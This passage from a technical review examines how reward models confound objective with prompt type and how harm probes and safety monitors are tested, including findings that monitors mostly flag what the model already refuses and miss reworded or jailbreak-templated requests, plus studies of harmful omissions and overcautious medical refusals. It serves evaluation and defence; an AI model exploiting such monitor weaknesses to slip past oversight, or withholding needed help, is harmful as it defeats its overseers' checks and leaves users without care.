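Crossed accuracy can be low for reasons other than confounding, such as careless labels or pairs that are hard to judge, so several match rates are necessary. The result at ρ = 0.5 is the baseline, and the fall from it as ρ rises is the evidence of confounding.

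Using prompt type is reasonable in a reward model whose single score has to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. An assistant ought to help with recipes and refuse to plan a bank robbery, and Bai and colleagues count it as a success that models trained on both parts of their data reward both behaviours. But many developers want separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness so that they can choose how to weigh them. If the helpfulness score falls for helpful answers to anything that resembles an attack, it already includes some harmlessness, and harmlessness then counts for more than the developer's weights suggest.

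### Labels for the missing objective

HH-RLHF has no crossed examples, so anyone who wants to run this test on it must create them. Siththaranjan and colleagues did so for a different purpose, to study what happens when the objective is hidden from the reward model. They first trained on the original labels, but the models learned to identify the type of prompt and judge responses by the objective that went with it, so the objective was not really hidden. They therefore relabelled a random half of the data under the opposite objective, which lowered the match rate to 0.5.

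GPT-3.5 supplied the new labels, following instructions based on those Anthropic gave its crowdworkers. For helpfulness, it was told to pick the more helpful and honest response and not to reward invented facts or idle chatter. For harmlessness, it was told to pick the more harmful response, as the crowdworkers had been, and the researchers reversed the label. In both cases it explained its reasoning before answering "A" or "B".

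To check the labels, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 judge examples under their original objective. It agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) cites agreement rates between human annotators as low as about 65%. GPT-3.5 may therefore be no worse than a second crowdworker, but that is a low standard for a test set.

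A rough calculation shows how much this noise limits the test. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that the person and GPT-3.5 find it equally often, with probability $q$, and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63$$

and $q$ is about 0.75. Even a perfect reward model would then match only about three quarters of the labels.

The crossed labels may be even less reliable. The 63% figure comes from examples that people had already judged under the same objective, and no such human judgments exist for the crossed ones. If both responses to a cooking question are harmless, for example, GPT-3.5 still has to name one as more harmful, and its choice may be close to arbitrary. OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests, so on red-teaming prompts it may rate a refusal as the more helpful response even when told to consider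 only helpfulness. The labels would then contain some of the confounding that the test is meant to detect, and a reward model that relied on prompt type would look better than it should.

These problems affect the two kinds of crossed example differently, so a builder should report accuracy on each kind separately. Allowing labellers to mark ties would help with the cooking questions. For red-teaming prompts, a few hundred human judgments of helpfulness would show how far GPT-3.5 can be trusted.

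Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed distributional preference learning, which can detect hidden objectives without any record of them. It predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. They then compute $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the text explains. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the combined, relabelled data. A low $r^2$ can warn of hidden objectives, but a high one is only weak evidence that the model isn't relying on prompt type. When the match rate is 1.0, the prompt reveals the objective, so a model can account for the difference between the two sets of labels by using the shortcut that the crossed test is meant to detect.

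### Two reward models at six match rates

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabelled data to measure the effect of the match rate. They trained reward models on 30,000 examples at six match rates from 0.5 to 1.0, with five random seeds. As in their UltraFeedback experiment, the reward models were small neural networks trained on fixed representations from Llama-3-8B.

They compared two ways of telling the model which objective applies. The Base model receives the objective as an additional input alongside the text's vector. The Multihead model passes the vector through shared layers, which produce a new representation, and then through one of two heads, depending on whether the objective is helpfulness or harmlessness. (A third, the Adversarial model, adds a penalty meant to keep prompt type out of the representation.)

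| Model | Crossed accuracy, ρ = 0.5 | Crossed accuracy, ρ = 1.0 | Fall | Share of the margin over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 54.9% | 5.1 points | 51% |
| Multihead | 62.9% | 53.8% | 9.1 points | 71% |

The falls are modest in percentage points but large relative to the models' margin over guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. Base lost half of that margin, and Multihead lost about 70% of it. Accuracy on matched examples rose over the same range, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen the models improve as they became worse at following the objective.

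Multihead was 2.9 points better than Base on crossed examples at a match rate of 0.5, probably because its separate heads make it easier to value the same feature differently under each objective, whereas Base has to learn how to combine the objective with the text. The advantage shrank to 0.4 points at 0.9, and at 1.0 Multihead was 1.1 points worse. With only five seeds, a reversal of about one point may not mean much. The loss of the advantage is more important, because real preference data such as HH-RLHF are more likely to lie at the upper end of this range.

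The fall in crossed accuracy could have two causes. As the match rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of crossed training examples drops from 15,000 to 3,000, so the models have less to learn from. The number of matched examples also rises from 15,000 to 27,000, which makes the shortcut more rewarding. To separate these effects, a builder could train one model on 3,000 crossed and 3,000 matched examples, and another on the same 6,000 plus 24,000 more matched ones. If the second model did worse on crossed examples despite having five times as much data, the additional matched data would be harmful. If it did as well or better, the main problem would be a shortage of crossed examples. Collecting more crossed examples would help in either case, but discarding matched ones would make sense only if the additional matched data were harmful.

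### How a shared representation can go wrong

The Multihead design follows the causal graph, in which the objective affects how a labeller values a response's features but not what those features are. The two-by-two example shows why a model with this design can still fail to learn the right features.

Suppose the shared layers output a single number. In the causal solution this number is $d$, the level of detail. The helpfulness head multiplies it by 1 and the harmlessness head by −1, and both heads are then right for every type of prompt.

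The shared layers could instead output

$$s = d \times t$$

which equals $d$ for ordinary prompts and $-d$ for red-teaming prompts. At a match rate of 1.0, the helpfulness head is trained only on ordinary prompts. There $s = d$, so it can multiply $s$ by 1 and correctly prefer detail. The harmlessness head is trained only on red-teaming prompts. There $s = -d$, so it can also multiply $s$ by 1 and correctly prefer brevity. The two heads are identical and the training loss is as low as in the causal solution. But if someone uses the helpfulness head on a red-teaming prompt, it receives $-d$ and prefers the brief response, which is wrong.

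Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trace Multihead's failure to its representation, which encodes prompt type along with the relevant features. This can happen because the architecture controls where the objective enters the model but not what the shared layers extract from the text, including the prompt.

Sharing layers between the two heads contributes to this problem. A model trained only on helpfulness judgments of ordinary prompts gains nothing from representing prompt type, because prompt type never varies in its data. When a second head is trained on red-teaming prompts, prompt type does vary in the data for the shared layers, and it becomes an easy shortcut for both heads. At match rates just below 1.0, the causal solution fits better than the shortcut, but only on the few crossed examples. Prompt type is also easy to detect in a language model's representations, while response quality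 is subtle and the labels are noisy. A small network with limited data may therefore learn the shortcut first and gain little from then learning the causal solution.

This suggests that anyone running the test should include two entirely separate models, one for each objective, as a baseline. Bai and colleagues found that single-objective models scored below chance on the other part of the data, which gives some reason to think that separate models would do well on this test. One would expect such scores if a model trained on helpfulness still preferred compliance when the prompt was an attack. Bai and colleagues could not check this directly because they had no helpfulness labels for red-teaming prompts. A drawback of separate models is that neither benefits from the other's data.

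Larger models may not solve the problem. Bai and colleagues found that increasing the weight on the harmlessness data tenfold reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. But all of their test examples were matched, so a model could also get the smaller drop by recognising prompt type more reliably, and it might then do worse on crossed examples.

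### Interpreting a crossed accuracy of 54%

The shortcut in the two-by-two example scores zero on crossed examples, but the real models scored about 54% and 55% at a match rate of 1.0. One reason is that helpfulness and harmlessness often favour the same response. For example, an incoherent or insulting reply is usually the worse response under both objectives. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) defines a pair of responses as conflicting if two reward functions would choose differently between them. If a share $k$ of pairs conflict, a model that applies the wrong objective perfectly scores $1 - k$ on crossed examples. Every pair conflicts in the two-by-two example, so $k$ is 1 and the score is zero.

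A crossed accuracy of 54% is ambiguous. The model could be barely better than guessing on every pair, or it could be judging expertly by the wrong objective, if the two objectives conflict on 46% of the pairs. The first model needs better features or more data, and the second needs to stop relying on prompt type. Label noise makes them harder to tell apart because it pulls every score towards 50%.

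A builder who has both labels for each pair can distinguish the two models by computing crossed accuracy only on pairs whose labels conflict. With clean labels, the guesser would score about 50% on those pairs, and the model using the wrong objective would score zero. This check would require more labelling for the relabelled data, because each pair, as Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the data, has one label, under either the original objective or the opposite one.

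The share of conflicting pairs in the training data also matters. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* studies reward models that infer a user's objective from a few of their earlier choices. The researchers trained three such models on data in which helpfulness and honesty conflicted on 50%, 75% or 100% of pairs, then tested them only on conflicting pairs. The model trained with 50% did significantly worse than the other two.

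In the crossed test, only training examples that are both crossed and conflicting are evidence against the shortcut. If the two kinds of prompt conflict equally often, the expected number of these among $N$ examples is $N(1-\rho)k$, where $\rho$ is the match rate and $k$ is the fraction of pairs that conflict. With $N = 30{,}000$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, the expected number is 1,500. The other 28,500 examples fit the shortcut and the correct rule equally well.

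Pitis and colleagues built a stricter test, in which each pair of responses to a prompt appears with two contexts that reverse the preference. Their "reasonable preference reversal" data contain more than 20,000 records. One prompt requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context favors the essay with verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other favors the essay that considers the economic effect on the food industry. A model that ignores the context scores exactly 50%, however well it judges essays in general. Existing reward models benefited from the context but did not make full use of it. After fine-tuning on such data, a model with 7 billion parameters used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

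The same design would work for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the objective as the context. It would not replace varying the match rate, because a model can fail a reversal test by ignoring context for reasons unrelated to confounding. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate data meant to have clear right answers, so the judgments are easier than those in HH-RLHF.

### What remains untested

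The source of the labels changes along with the match rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that people labelled the matched examples and GPT-3.5 labelled the crossed ones. A model trained at 0.5 therefore learns from both sets of labels, while a model trained at 1.0 learns only from human labels and is then tested on GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5's labels favour, for example, a different length or tone than people's do, crossed accuracy would fall as the match rate rises even if no model used prompt type. A builder could rule this out by having GPT-3.5 relabel the matched examples, so that all the labels come from one source.

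It is also unclear whether the result holds for reward models whose encoder changes during training, as is usual. Fine-tuning the whole model might help, since the encoder could learn subtler features of the responses than a fixed vector provides. It might also hurt, because the encoder could make prompt type more prominent. Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the relabelled data and reached 68.2% accuracy on the human helpfulness labels, against 72.6% when they trained on helpfulness alone. That shows some loss of accuracy from combining the objectives in a score that doesn't specify which one applies, but all of those test examples are matched and the training data had a single match rate. Network size may also matter. A small network may use prompt type because it can't learn anything better from 30,000 noisy examples, and a larger one with more data might not.

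The test also gives the model the correct objective, which a deployed system may have to guess. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two sources of error. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in reward between two responses in context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of it, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model infers. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

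The crossed test measures only the first term on the right, the error that remains when the model is given the correct context. The second term is the change in the prediction caused by inferring the wrong context. A system that infers the objective from the type of prompt will tend to get it wrong on the crossed examples, so its errors in use could be larger than those the test measures.

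## Choosing what a harm score should predict

Before testing a harm score, a builder has to decide what it should predict. It could predict whether a request is harmful, whether the model's response is unsafe, or whether an action leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. People use the word "harm" for all three, and a score that predicts one of them well may be useless for another.

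*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained one probe to predict harmful requests and another to predict unsafe responses. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the model declined. The first probe scored the prompt 0.998 and the second scored it 0.069. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and the response was safe. A company looking for abusive users would want the first score, while a developer who wants to know how often the model misbehaves would want the second. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that recognising harmful requests and producing harmful responses can also be separated inside a model. After much of a model's ability to produce harmful responses was disabled, it could still recognise harmful requests and explain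 their risks.

The instructions given to a judge can determine which target a score measures, as the treatment of refusals shows. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares language models that monitor conversations under different instructions. The monitors built on nine models flagged the refusal message itself in 78% to 99% of cases when the instructions were about content, but almost never when they were about actions. The judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) follows a stricter rule, under which a response is harmful only if it supplies concrete, usable help with the harmful request, whatever the user intended. Refusals, corrections and general discussion count as safe. A builder should write down such a rule before collecting any labels.

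### Harm compared with what would have happened otherwise

A response can be safe under that rule and still leave someone worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define this third kind of harm by comparing an action with a default action. Suppose someone takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and outcome $y$ follows. Let $\bar a$ be the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ the outcome it would have produced, and $U$ the utility of the person affected. The harm is

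$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

The sum covers every outcome that might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. Because of the maximum, only outcomes better than the actual one add to the harm. A matching formula for benefit counts only outcomes worse than the actual one.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected values are:

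| Action | Survival rate | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, half of whom would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is the gain in survival.

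A randomised trial could not distinguish the two treatments, because 80% of patients survive under either. From the survival rates alone, the expected harm of either treatment could be anything from 0, if all the patients who died would have died anyway, to 0.2, if they would all have lived. Randomisation can't show what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, so measuring this kind of harm requires a causal model, or at least assumptions about one, as well as outcome data.

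Richens and colleagues prove that ignoring this can lead an agent to choose needlessly harmful actions when conditions change. They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Rewards learned from human feedback are factual in this sense. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. For any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make an agent that maximises the objective choose strictly harmful actions, even if it retrains under the new conditions. The result assumes that the person cares about outcomes and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default action.

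The theorem shows that no fixed set of penalties will always work. A developer could penalise deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, for example, but that penalty might favour the more harmful treatment if the effects of the treatments changed. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is. The researchers propose subtracting a multiple of the counterfactual harm from the utility, which avoids the problem but requires the causal model. In their model of doses of an antipsychotic drug, a dose lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but the treatment effect by only 2%.

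The result also depends on the default action. *Counterfactual harm* argues in an appendix that no single default suits every case. A bystander with no duty to treat a dying patient causes no harm by walking past, because the default is to do nothing. A doctor who leaves the patient untreated against guidelines does cause harm, because the default is treatment. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility level instead of a default action. Richens and colleagues object that this can blame people who merely failed to help.

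The choice of default matters for chatbots because a refusal looks harmless if the default is to say nothing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems' medical advice on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated each possible action in a case by how far its benefits outweighed its harms. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, which a classifier that detects dangerous statements would miss.

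Even a rubric that includes omissions can miss most of them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores harmful statements and harmful omissions separately in 60 clinical scenarios designed so that caution conflicts with good care. One detailed evaluation found some harm from omission in 551 responses, but a second AI judge gave 477 of them a score of zero. Doctors who used the second judge's rubric agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras attributes the discrepancy to the rubric rather than to careless judging, because the rubric limits how badly a refusal can score if it refers the user elsewhere for help.

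Few harm probes attempt to measure counterfactual harm. Their labels usually come from people who read a text but can't see what the user would have done without it. A builder with only these labels should describe the score as a measure of requests or responses, and leave claims about people's welfare to studies that specify a default for comparison.

### How refusals confuse requests with responses

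Requests and responses are easier to label, but prompt type confounds them. Language models refuse most openly harmful requests, so these requests usually get safe responses. Ordinary requests also get safe responses, so nearly all unsafe responses follow harmful requests. A score that detects only the type of request can therefore appear to predict the model's behaviour.

The usual measure of such scores is again AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, Llama gave 49 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests. Suppose that all 49 followed harmful requests, and that a score identifies harmful requests perfectly but contains no other information. Of the 951 safe responses, 500 followed ordinary requests, which the score ranks below every unsafe case. The other 451 followed harmful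 requests, which it can only tie with. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC for unsafe responses is

$$\frac{500 + 0.5 \times 451}{951} \approx 0.76$$

The score doesn't distinguish harmful requests that the model will refuse from those it will answer, even though it may appear moderately good at predicting behaviour. As an alarm for unsafe responses, it would be wrong about nine times in ten.

The opposite mistake is to treat a score that detects the model's decision to refuse as a detector of harmful requests. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared activations in 15 language models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply, where activations also reflect what the model is about to do. On test data similar to the training data, monitors at both positions had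 an AUROC of at least 0.998 for harmful requests. Only further tests showed that most monitors at the second position were detecting the model's decision to refuse.

Classifiers that judge responses can have a related fault. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a data set for training such classifiers, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". A classifier trained on these data can treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety, although a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content. The researchers found that several widely used classifiers do this to some extent.

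### Comparing probes with safety judges

*Latent Safety Probes* shows how much a harm probe's apparent quality depends on the test. Li and colleagues studied instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models in five scenarios. The scenarios varied whether a request looked like part of a test, changed the persona in the conversation, added jailbreak templates, mixed languages, or had the user press the model to agree.

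The researchers set eleven checks for any claim about a probe. Eight concern prediction. For example, a probe must keep most of its accuracy when the prompts are reworded, work on types of harm absent from its training data, and fall to chance when trained on shuffled labels. Two others test whether the probe has found a cause of the model's behaviour, and the last is a stress test with no pass mark. The probes passed five of the eight predictive checks within the range tested, and results on the other three were incomplete or mixed. The causal check that required three methods to agree failed in all four families.

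The conclusions depended on what the probes were compared with. In the scenario about test-like requests, the probes beat a simple search for refusal phrases by an average of 0.385 in AUROC, but this meant little because the search did worse than chance on the instruction-tuned models. The researchers then compared the probes with safety judges, separate language models that rate texts as safe or unsafe. On harmful requests, the probes scored 0.98 and three judges combined scored 0.90, though much of that lead came from the judges' poor results on Gemma. On unsafe responses, the probes scored 0.83 and the combined judges 0.84. Against the best single judge for each target, the probes led by 0.018 on requests and trailed by 0.010 on responses.

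These last differences are too small to establish a winner, especially since the researchers chose both the best judge and the best type of probe after seeing the results. But the probes came close to the judges on unsafe responses even though they used only the prompt and the judges read the finished response. A probe that is nearly as accurate as a judge could let a developer act before the model has written anything.

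Li and colleagues also describe errors that are easy to repeat. In one early comparison, the safety judge being compared with the probe had also supplied the labels, so it scored a perfect 1.00. In another, a judge's scores ran in the wrong direction, so its AUROC on Qwen appeared to be 0.150 and the probe appeared to lead by 0.818. After the correction, the judge scored 0.938 and the lead shrank to 0.030. Comparisons should therefore use the same items and labels for every predictor, and none of the labels should come from a predictor being compared.

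Identical labels are of little use if judges disagree about what they mean. In the scenario where users pressed the model to agree, two large general-purpose judges agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A specialised safety classifier agreed with them much less, with kappas of only 0.24 and 0.28. The probes did poorly in this scenario, but with labels this uncertain it is hard to tell whether the probes or the labels were at fault.

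### Length and item numbers

In the persona scenario, the probes beat their comparator by an average of 0.204, but a classifier that Li and colleagues then fitted on response length alone did better than the probe score on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. On Llama, its AUROC was 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe score. The probe score was ahead only on Mistral, by 0.025.

An AUROC of 0.995 means that length almost completely separates the two labels. One plausible reason is that refusals tend to be shorter than answers. A high score on the Llama data would therefore have been little evidence that the probe measured unsafe behaviour, because a measure of length could also score high. The result does not show that the probe relied on length. To guard against this confound, a builder can report how well length alone predicts the labels and compare safe and unsafe responses of similar length.

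In the scenario about test-like requests, some prompts presented the request as a numbered item in a test, and the numbers were correlated with the label, so a probe could predict the label partly from the item number. AUROC fell by only 0.007 in the rewording check, but that check couldn't reveal this flaw because it changed the requests and left the numbers in place. Some requests also appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could do well by remembering them.

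The researchers later fixed both flaws in a separate study. They gave every item the same number and kept all copies of a request together when splitting the data. The 1,000 prompts contained 700 distinct texts. They trained new probes to predict directly whether the response was unsafe from the activations at the prompt's last token. A response counted as unsafe if at least three of four AI judges labelled it unsafe. On Llama, the new probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 (95% interval 0.967 to 0.995).

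This result is higher than the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that the repairs improved the probe, because the training labels and the models' responses also changed. The repaired study is better evidence because it removed two ways for a probe to succeed without predicting behaviour. But near-duplicate requests may remain, and any errors the judges share affect both the training and the test labels.

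### Testing within one prompt type

Even 0.983 could partly reflect the difference between harmful and ordinary requests. Li and colleagues therefore tested the probes on the 500 harmful requests alone, where a score that only detects whether a request is harmful would get an AUROC of 0.5. The table compares their results with the AUROC that a perfect detector of harmful requests would get on all 1,000 prompts. I calculated that figure as above, again assuming that every unsafe response followed a harmful request.

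| Model | Unsafe responses | Perfect request detector, all prompts | Behaviour probe, all prompts | Behaviour probe, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.76 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.76 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.80 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

All four probes predicted behaviour among harmful requests much better than chance, so they did more than recognise prompt type. But including ordinary requests raised every probe's score and changed the ranking. Mistral's probe scored slightly higher than Qwen's on the full set of prompts but lower on harmful requests alone. The differences between models are uncertain because there were few unsafe responses. Even on the full set, the interval for Qwen ran from 0.807 to 0.947. A builder comparing probes this way may need many more harmful requests than ordinary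 ones, since a well-behaved model answers few harmful requests unsafely.

Testing within one prompt type removes differences between types, but requests of the same type still differ. For example, some harmful requests are blunter than others, and most models refuse the blunter ones. Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words of a prompt could partly predict which harmful prompts a given model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.62. The classifier had no access to the model, so it must have picked up features that make models in general refuse.

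To control for this, they compared only prompts that the same share of other models had refused. They applied the test to Latent Guard, a monitor that checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful or harmless prompts. With this control, its AUROC for predicting which harmful prompts the model itself would refuse fell from 0.71 to 0.59 at the end of the request, and from 0.90 to 0.76 just before the reply. At the later position, the monitor was therefore still tracking that model's decision. This is useful for predicting what the model will do, but it makes the monitor a poor safeguard against the model's mistakes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that seven monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones, although most had an AUROC above 0.85.

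A monitor should also be compared with the model's own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. On a set of reworded prompts, Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, caught 44% of the harmful ones, while the model refused 32%. Some of this gain arose because they identified refusals by searching for standard phrases. Of 135 sampled responses to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in other words. Using the same search to label unsafe responses would have mislabelled about nine in ten of that sample.

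## Testing whether a harm probe reads harm or wording

A harm probe with a clear target and accurate labels can still work mainly by recognising how people usually word harmful requests. A probe scores one text at a time, so features don't cancel out as they do when a reward model compares two responses that share them. Any difference between the harmful and harmless training examples can therefore affect the score, including topic, vocabulary, length, layout, and whether the text is a question or a command.

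These differences are often large, because researchers tend to take harmful and harmless examples from separate collections. The harmful examples commonly come from AdvBench, a list of harmful commands, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Any feature that identifies the collection then predicts the label, both in training and in a test set drawn from the same two collections.

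### Unfamiliar data and word counts

The simplest check is to test the probe on collections of prompts that were not in its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on Alpaca and one collection of harmful prompts, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate for all seven language models. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful prompts, accuracy was between 0% and 43%. Larger language models did not help, and the 0% came from a probe on Gemma-3-27B.

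AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy here is the share of prompts that the probe flagged at a fixed threshold. This share can be low for two reasons. The probe may still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones but score them below a threshold that suited the training data, in which case lowering the threshold fixes the problem. Or the probe may no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, which no change of threshold can fix.

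Results on Dolly, an unfamiliar set of harmless instructions, suggest that the probes also got worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. The Gemma-3-27B probe that missed every HarmBench prompt flagged 10% of the Dolly prompts. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. But each of these figures comes from a single threshold. The Gemma probe's two figures are compatible with any AUROC from 0 to 0.90, so a lower threshold might still have separated the two sets fairly well.

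Sentence form may explain part of the failure. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, while Alpaca is mostly commands. A probe could separate them by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would then miss AdvBench and HarmBench, which are mostly commands.

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that uses only how often words and short phrases occur. On familiar collections, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Probes on a language model's first layer, where little processing has taken place, reached 94% to 98%. Because word and phrase counts are enough to score well on familiar collections, a probe's high accuracy there doesn't show that it uses anything more. It doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary either, since two classifiers can reach the same answers from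 different evidence.

Comparing probes with word-frequency classifiers on unfamiliar data is more informative, but the results conflict. Li and colleagues applied fixed probes for harmful requests to data from an outside source and obtained AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, against 0.607 for a word-frequency classifier. Mishra and colleagues rewrote harmful and harmless requests with new wording, persuasive arguments and jailbreak templates. A word-frequency classifier ranked these rewritten requests by harm more accurately than the original Latent Guard, read at the end of the request, in every model they tested.

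Latent Guard is a weak representative of probes, however. Ordinary linear probes did about as well on the rewritten requests as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a much smaller model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. This suggests that the large model's activations added little to what a small model could extract from the same text. It doesn't mean that the probes only detect words, because sentence embeddings contain more than vocabulary. A builder should therefore use both baselines and train them on the same examples as the probe.

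### Changing the content but keeping the sentence

A more direct test changes the harmful content and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of the altered ones correctly.

The paper's account of this result is confusing. It predicts that a classifier that understood harm would do worse on the altered prompts, and one table caption says that accuracy on them stayed high. But the altered prompts are harmless, so a good classifier should label them "harmless" and score well. An accuracy of 8% to 37% means that the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful.

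The researchers next had GPT-4o paraphrase the altered prompts, which kept the innocent content but changed the sentence form. They did this for AdvBench and HarmBench with three language models. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so false alarms fell to 17% or less. The results fit into a table of content and form:

| Content | Original sentence form | New sentence form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all flagged | No result |
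| Harmless | 63% to 92% flagged | 0% to 17% flagged |

The bottom row is good evidence that sentence form affects the score, because the content is harmless in both cells. But the altered prompts were also close copies of prompts in the training data, which may have raised the false-alarm rate. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also resemble Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model generated, so the probes may have responded to a familiar style.

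The empty cell matters because a probe could pass the paraphrase test by labelling every paraphrase harmless. To rule this out, a builder should paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way and check that the probe still flags them. Mishra and colleagues come close to this test with their rewritten requests. On those requests, at the same false-alarm rate as the model's own refusals, Latent Guard and the probes at the end of the request caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused.

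Language models may themselves associate sentence forms with subjects. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different grammatical pattern for each subject. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed 94% of the facts when the sentence followed the pattern for its own subject, but only 40% when it followed another subject's pattern. Within a subject, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time when key words were replaced with their opposites. A probe trained on such a model's activations could inherit the association between form and subject. However, Shaib and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their activations, and real training data rarely tie a subject to a single pattern. The association could plausibly explain the false alarms on altered prompts, but their result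 does not show that it does.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Content swaps can produce sentences that nobody would write. Hard negatives avoid this because they are natural, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Wang and colleagues found that their probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts.

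A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is not enough, however. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built probes that flagged at most 1.2% of its safe prompts and then failed on a stricter test. Schwarz trained one probe for each of five language models on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a further 100 AdvBench prompts. The stricter test used pairs of requests on the same topic. In a pair about malware, for example, one request might seek help deploying it and the other help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed all 450. The main set has 70 pairs:

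| Measure | Range across five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC on AdvBench and XSTest | 0.996 to 0.999 |
| AUROC on the 70 pairs | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 83% to 93% |
| Harmful requests caught at the original threshold | 94% to 100% |
| Harmless requests flagged at the original threshold | 69% to 99% |
| Average error rate after resetting the threshold | 23% to 33% |

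The probes usually scored the harmful request above its harmless partner, but they could not separate harmful requests from harmless ones in general. Suppose a score depends mostly on topic and a little on harm. The harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about picking locks score 5 and 4. The order is right in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about locks also flags the harmless one about malware. Three of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request come out right, so the AUROC is 0.75.

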